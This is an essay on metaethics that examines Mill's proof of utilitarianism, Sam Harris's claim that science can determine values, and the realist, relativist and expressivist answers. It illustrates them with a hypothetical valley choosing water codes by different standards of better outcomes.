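Critics usually begin by objecting that "desirable" means worth desiring, whereas "visible" only means able to be seen, and people desire many things that are not worth desiring. Mill, however, says that desire is evidence of desirability, not that the two are the same. This is reasonable, because if nobody ever wanted a thing, even after experiencing it, it would be difficult to persuade anyone that it was worth having. But if desire is evidence, we have to weigh all of it, including people's desires for revenge and for higher status than their neighbours.

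The step from each person's happiness to everyone's is weaker. Each household's happiness is good for that household, but it doesn't follow that any of the valley's hundred households has a reason to care about the total. A defender of Mill can reply that he means only that if each household's happiness is a good, all of it together is a larger good. But this reply treats each household's happiness as good for the valley as a whole, when Mill had said only that it was good for the household. Even if we allow this, the proof doesn't show that we should compare codes by adding up happiness. Someone who judges codes by how the worst off fare also counts every household's happiness as a good, but disagrees with Mill about how to combine these goods.

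Mill anticipated doubts about the fourth step. He admits that people want money and virtue for their own sakes, but says that these began as means to happiness and then became parts of it. Money, for example, is in itself no more desirable than a heap of pebbles, but some people want to own it more than they want to spend it. He also says that finding a thing pleasant and desiring it are two ways of naming the same psychological fact. That makes the step hard to refute, but the claim that everyone desires only happiness then no longer tells us much about what people want. If an upstream farmer wants above all to be richer than the people downstream, then being richer than them counts as part of his happiness.

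### Whether science can supply the standard

The best-known recent attempt to settle the matter with facts is *The Moral Landscape* (2010), by the neuroscientist Sam Harris. Harris (2011) argues in *Response to Critics of The Moral Landscape* that values depend on conscious minds, which can flourish or suffer. He reasons that because minds are part of nature, there are facts about what makes them flourish, and science can in principle discover these facts. Questions about values therefore have right and wrong answers. Harris pictures all the possible ways of living as a landscape, with many peaks of well-being and many more low places. The lowest point is the worst possible misery for everyone, which he thinks anyone who understands the words must call bad.

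The philosopher Russell Blackford objected that Harris starts by assuming that well-being is the fundamental value, and that no scientist discovered this. Harris replied that every science makes assumptions of this kind. Scientists assume that people should respect evidence and avoid contradictions, and doctors assume that health is worth having. Harris sees no reason to hold a science of morality to a stricter standard.

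Harris later offered $2,000 for the best short essay against his thesis, and $20,000 for one that changed his mind. Blackford chose the winner, by the philosophy teacher Ryan Born, from more than 400 entries, and Harris published it in *The Moral Landscape Challenge* (2014). Born argues that the values of science guide research without dictating its results. Respect for evidence, for example, did not tell physicists which theory to accept. But if we assume that well-being is the only thing of value in itself and that people ought to maximise it, we have settled the main questions of moral theory before the research begins. Born also rejects the comparison with medicine. We could hardly make sense of a medicine that did not aim at health, but we can make sense of moralities that rank something else above well-being, because serious philosophers have defended several.

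Harris (2014), in *Clarifying the Moral Landscape*, answers that the assumptions of science not only guide research but also determine what we find reasonable at every stage. He uses "science" for any careful attempt to form true beliefs, so a plumber testing a pipe is thinking like a scientist, and he does not mind if readers prefer another word. In *Science Cannot Determine Human Values* (2016), Earp argues that science can inform moral reasoning but must play a subservient role in it, and that secular moral philosophy can help us determine our values. Harris does not have to deny this if "science" includes moral philosophy, so his broad use of the word removes much of the disagreement.

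Harris is right that every inquiry starts from something its practitioners cannot prove. But people who reject logic altogether cannot argue for their position without relying on it, while a villager who rejects the total standard in favour of the worst-off standard can argue without relying on the total standard. Agreement about the worst possible misery also does little to settle the villagers' dispute. If the canal dried up and every household starved, all the villagers would call it a disaster, whatever their standard, but they would still disagree about Codes B and C. In his report as judge, Blackford similarly asked whether agreement about the worst case could give us an uncontroversial ranking of all the others. Harris allows that people who prefer different peaks may have disagreements they can't resolve, but he expects such cases to be rare because human beings are so alike.

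Harris also changes what "ought" means. He takes "You shouldn't lie" to mean that lying complicates people's lives, damages reputations and undermines trust, and he denies that anyone is obliged to be good. These definitions let him derive an "ought" from facts, but an upstream farmer can accept both the definitions and the facts and still take the water.

Blackford had raised this problem with the example of Alice, who is told that an act would be best for the world and asks why that should matter to her. Harris answers that Alice may not know what she is missing, and that if we could change her brain so that she fitted into a flourishing society, she would see that her old preferences were mistaken. That could be true of someone who has never experienced friendship. But as a general test it could also justify a caste system, because a different change to her brain could make her equally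 sure that a caste system was best. We already need a standard of better outcomes to judge which change would be an improvement.

### Four places to stop

If the chain of reasons has to end, the main positions in metaethics differ on what kind of thing it ends with.

#### A truth about value

A realist can say that the chain ends with a truth. In a review that Harris quotes, the philosopher Thomas Nagel says that a world where everyone is as miserable as possible is worse than one where everyone is happy, and that this is as obvious as the fact that elephants are larger than mice. He asks what makes it true that 2 + 2 = 4. Some things, he says, are "just true", and he sees no good argument that value judgments can't be among them. If he is right, stopping at a truth about value is no more arbitrary than stopping at a truth of arithmetic.

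This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a claim without further support must be a mere preference. But people who started from the view that every moral truth depends on what people accept would have to give up that view, at least about what makes outcomes better.

Realists must also explain how we recognise the true standard. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, thought we knew the most basic moral principles by intuition. *Moral Principles* objects that this leaves people with conflicting intuitions no rational way to settle their disagreement. This problem doesn't arise in Nagel's example, which nobody disputes, but the canal villagers disagree about whether one more sack for each of the worst off matters more than 20 more sacks in total, and neither answer is as obvious as the size of elephants.

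The article follows Kant in looking for principles that people must accept to have an objective moral discussion at all. One of them is impartiality. If a correct moral judgment is one that anybody could in principle reach, people must base it on features of the act or the situation, not on who is judging. This may well be true, but all three of the valley's standards meet the requirement. The article acknowledges that its principles are not enough to settle particular cases.

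#### A standard that belongs to a group

Relativists can treat "better" as incomplete until we say whose standard we mean. If the people of one valley judge codes by how the worst off fare, then Code B is better by their standard, as anyone can confirm from the table. People who measure in miles do not have to prove that miles are the true unit of length, and the people of the valley likewise do not have to prove that their standard is right for everyone. When they ask which code to adopt, they want to know which is better by the standard they hold.

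The relativist's approach works well while the group agrees on a standard. Distances in miles and kilometres never conflict, because we can convert one into the other, but the best code by the total standard differs from the best code by the worst-off standard, and the valley can live by only one. If the upstream families hold one standard and the downstream families another, the relativist can describe the disagreement accurately but has no neutral way to resolve it. Relativists also have to accept that if a slaveholding society's standard doesn't count outcomes for slaves, its code may be better relative to that standard than a code without slavery.

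#### An attitude that others may share

Expressivists hold that a standard expresses an attitude or a plan, so they can endorse one without having to support a claim of fact. Smart takes this approach. He assumes that ultimate moral principles depend on people's attitudes and gives up any attempt to prove utilitarianism. Instead he appeals to "generalized benevolence", the wish for everyone to be happy, which he thinks is present in any group with whom it is worth discussing ethics.

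Smart can still argue with people. He can clear up confusions, show that following some rule in a particular case would cause suffering for no benefit to anyone, and point out inconsistencies, since even "Boo to snakes" is inconsistent with "Hurrah for reptiles". He does not expect to convince everyone, and does not think this counts against his view.

Smart also discusses a case from the philosopher H. J. McCloskey in which a sheriff can prevent riots that would kill hundreds of people only by framing and executing an innocent man. Smart says a utilitarian must accept that the sheriff should do it, but he is unhappy with both this conclusion and its opposite. In some moods he wants to correct his feelings about particular cases by the general principle, and in others he wants to correct the principle by his feelings. He doubts that any ethical system will satisfy all of a person's attitudes,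 let alone everybody's.

The larger difficulty in the canal case is that benevolent people can still disagree about which standard to use. A villager who wishes all the neighbours well might want the largest harvest, or might care most about the families with the least. Smart concedes that he finds it harder to argue against people who combine a concern for happiness with a principle of fair distribution. Their disagreement with him comes from a second attitude rather than from confusion or hard-heartedness, and he does not share that attitude, or shares it only in some moods.

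#### An end that people already have

A more practical answer is that people who share a goal do not need to justify it to one another. A patient who wants to recover does not ask the doctor to prove that health is good. Likewise, if all the villagers want no child to go hungry, they can compare codes without first giving a philosopher a further justification for that goal. Harris's comparison with medicine supports this point better than it supports the claim that science can discover values.

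O'Connor and colleagues defend a similar view after rejecting Kitcher's way of handling conflicts between the functions of ethics. They think we can't find a deeper justification than the ordinary reasons people give, such as the effect of a policy on the lives of those they care about. People can admit that these are merely their own values and still stand up for them.

How much this answer achieves depends on who has to share the end. If everyone who lives under the code must share it, one person who doesn't, such as Alice, is enough to prevent the justification. If only the majority must share it, they have justified the code only to themselves and will be imposing it on the rest. In the valley, the 90 downstream households could all agree to judge codes by how the worst off fare. That would explain why they want Code B, but it would not give the ten upstream households a reason to want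 it.

The majority can still argue with someone who does not share their end. They can correct factual mistakes, such as an upstream farmer's belief that Code C would ruin the upper fields. They can appeal to other ends the farmer has, such as the respect of the neighbours, which is how Foot thought people could have reasons to be moral. They can also point out that the farmer would complain about similar treatment. If none of this works, they can call the farmer selfish and enforce the code. O'Connor and colleagues accept that people can show that such opponents are cruel or unfair, but not that they misunderstand what ethics is. Blackford thinks nothing else could bind Alice.

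This may be enough for many purposes. People lock up violent criminals without first persuading them that violence is bad. But the upstream farmers are not violent, and some of them may have thought about fairness as carefully as anyone else in the valley. When the minority is reasonable, telling them "we share this end and you do not" sounds much more like pointing out that they are outnumbered than giving them a justification.

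### What people can settle without agreeing on a standard

Villagers who disagree about the standard may still agree about a code. Suppose someone finds a leak in the canal, the villagers add a rule to Code A requiring everyone to help repair it, and every household then has one more sack. The total goes up, the worst off do better and nobody loses, so the villagers can adopt the new rule without discussing realism or relativism.

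Even Code A's advantage over no code can be disputed. It gives every household more grain but widens the gap between an upstream and a downstream household from 25 sacks to 29. Someone who cared only about that gap would prefer no code. Few people care about equality in this way, because it would mean preferring that everyone be poorer, so a defender of Code A can reasonably set that standard aside. But doing so is a judgment about standards that doesn't follow from the harvest figures.

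The standards agree less often when the choice between codes is closer. The total standard and the worst-off standard both rank each of the three codes above having no code, but they rank B and C differently. If a code helped some households a great deal and harmed others slightly, people would have to decide how much gain to one household makes up for how much loss to another, and the answer would depend on the standard.

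#### Whose outcomes count

The standards discussed so far rank outcomes for a given group of people, but they do not determine who belongs to it. Suppose another village of 50 households lies further down the river. Each household there harvests 10 sacks if the valley adopts Code B, but only 8 if it adopts Code C, which uses more water.

| | Valley only | Valley and lower village |
| --- | --- | --- |
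| Code B | 1,400 | 1,900 |
| Code C | 1,420 | 1,820 |

Two people who both judge codes by the total harvest will disagree if one counts the lower village and the other doesn't. They can't settle this by appealing to the total, because they have to decide who counts before they can add it up.

Smart describes his ultimate aim as good consequences for all mankind, "or perhaps for all sentient beings". He imagines a utilitarian who values only the happiness of his own species and compares this to the ethics of a tribe. He thinks that whether other species count matters little in practice for now, apart from cases like factory farming, but would matter a great deal if people could produce a superior species or a conscious machine. He also thinks it parochial to give future generations less weight than present ones. People who already care about everybody will probably agree, but "parochial" is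 a criticism only to someone who thinks the boundary should be wider.

Harris has the same difficulty with his claim that rewarding lives should be available to everyone, not just a privileged few. *Can Science Justify Universal Human Rights?* examines this claim in its criticism of his book. Even if psychologists discovered exactly what makes people flourish, a ruling caste could use their findings to flourish at everyone else's expense.

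Facts can still change people's minds about whom to count. Defenders of slavery often claimed that enslaved people were content or felt less pain, and someone who excluded them for that reason would have to reconsider on learning that the claim was false. Other people draw the boundary by birth or nationality without being mistaken about anyone's capacity to suffer. A shared end is most needed in reasoning with these people, who are also the least likely to share it.

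### Whether other moralities have a better foundation

The demand for a final ground also applies to people who do not judge codes by their effects. Someone who holds that lying is wrong whatever the consequences can be asked why, and if they answer that lying treats people as tools, they will have to say what is wrong with that. Ross thought we could simply see that such principles are true. Kant looked for principles that any rational being must accept. Either may be right, but both are answers about where justification stops, and a utilitarian such as Sidgwick can give them too. Smart argues that without Ross's claim to see moral truth, a basic duty to keep promises looks too much like a social convention to serve as an ultimate principle.

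Contractarians stop the justification at each person's own ends. People rarely ask an upstream farmer to justify wanting more grain, so this stopping point attracts less attention than the others. Someone could still ask why the farmer's wants, rather than anyone's needs, should decide what the farmer has reason to do.

Harris argues that other moral theories also depend on consequences. He says no one would defend Kant's principle if following it reliably made everyone miserable. That is plausible, but it shows only that consequences matter, and other things could matter too. A person can refuse to follow a rule that would ruin everyone and still think it wrong to break a promise to gain one extra sack of grain.

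So the lack of a further ground is no reason to prefer another kind of morality to one justified by its effects. But it is a bigger problem for people who turned to effects to avoid relying on moral claims. Ross never suggested that anyone could derive duties from observation, whereas a person who says "I don't believe in moral truth, I just look at what works" does suggest something like that. That person has to explain what "works" means without relying on a moral claim.
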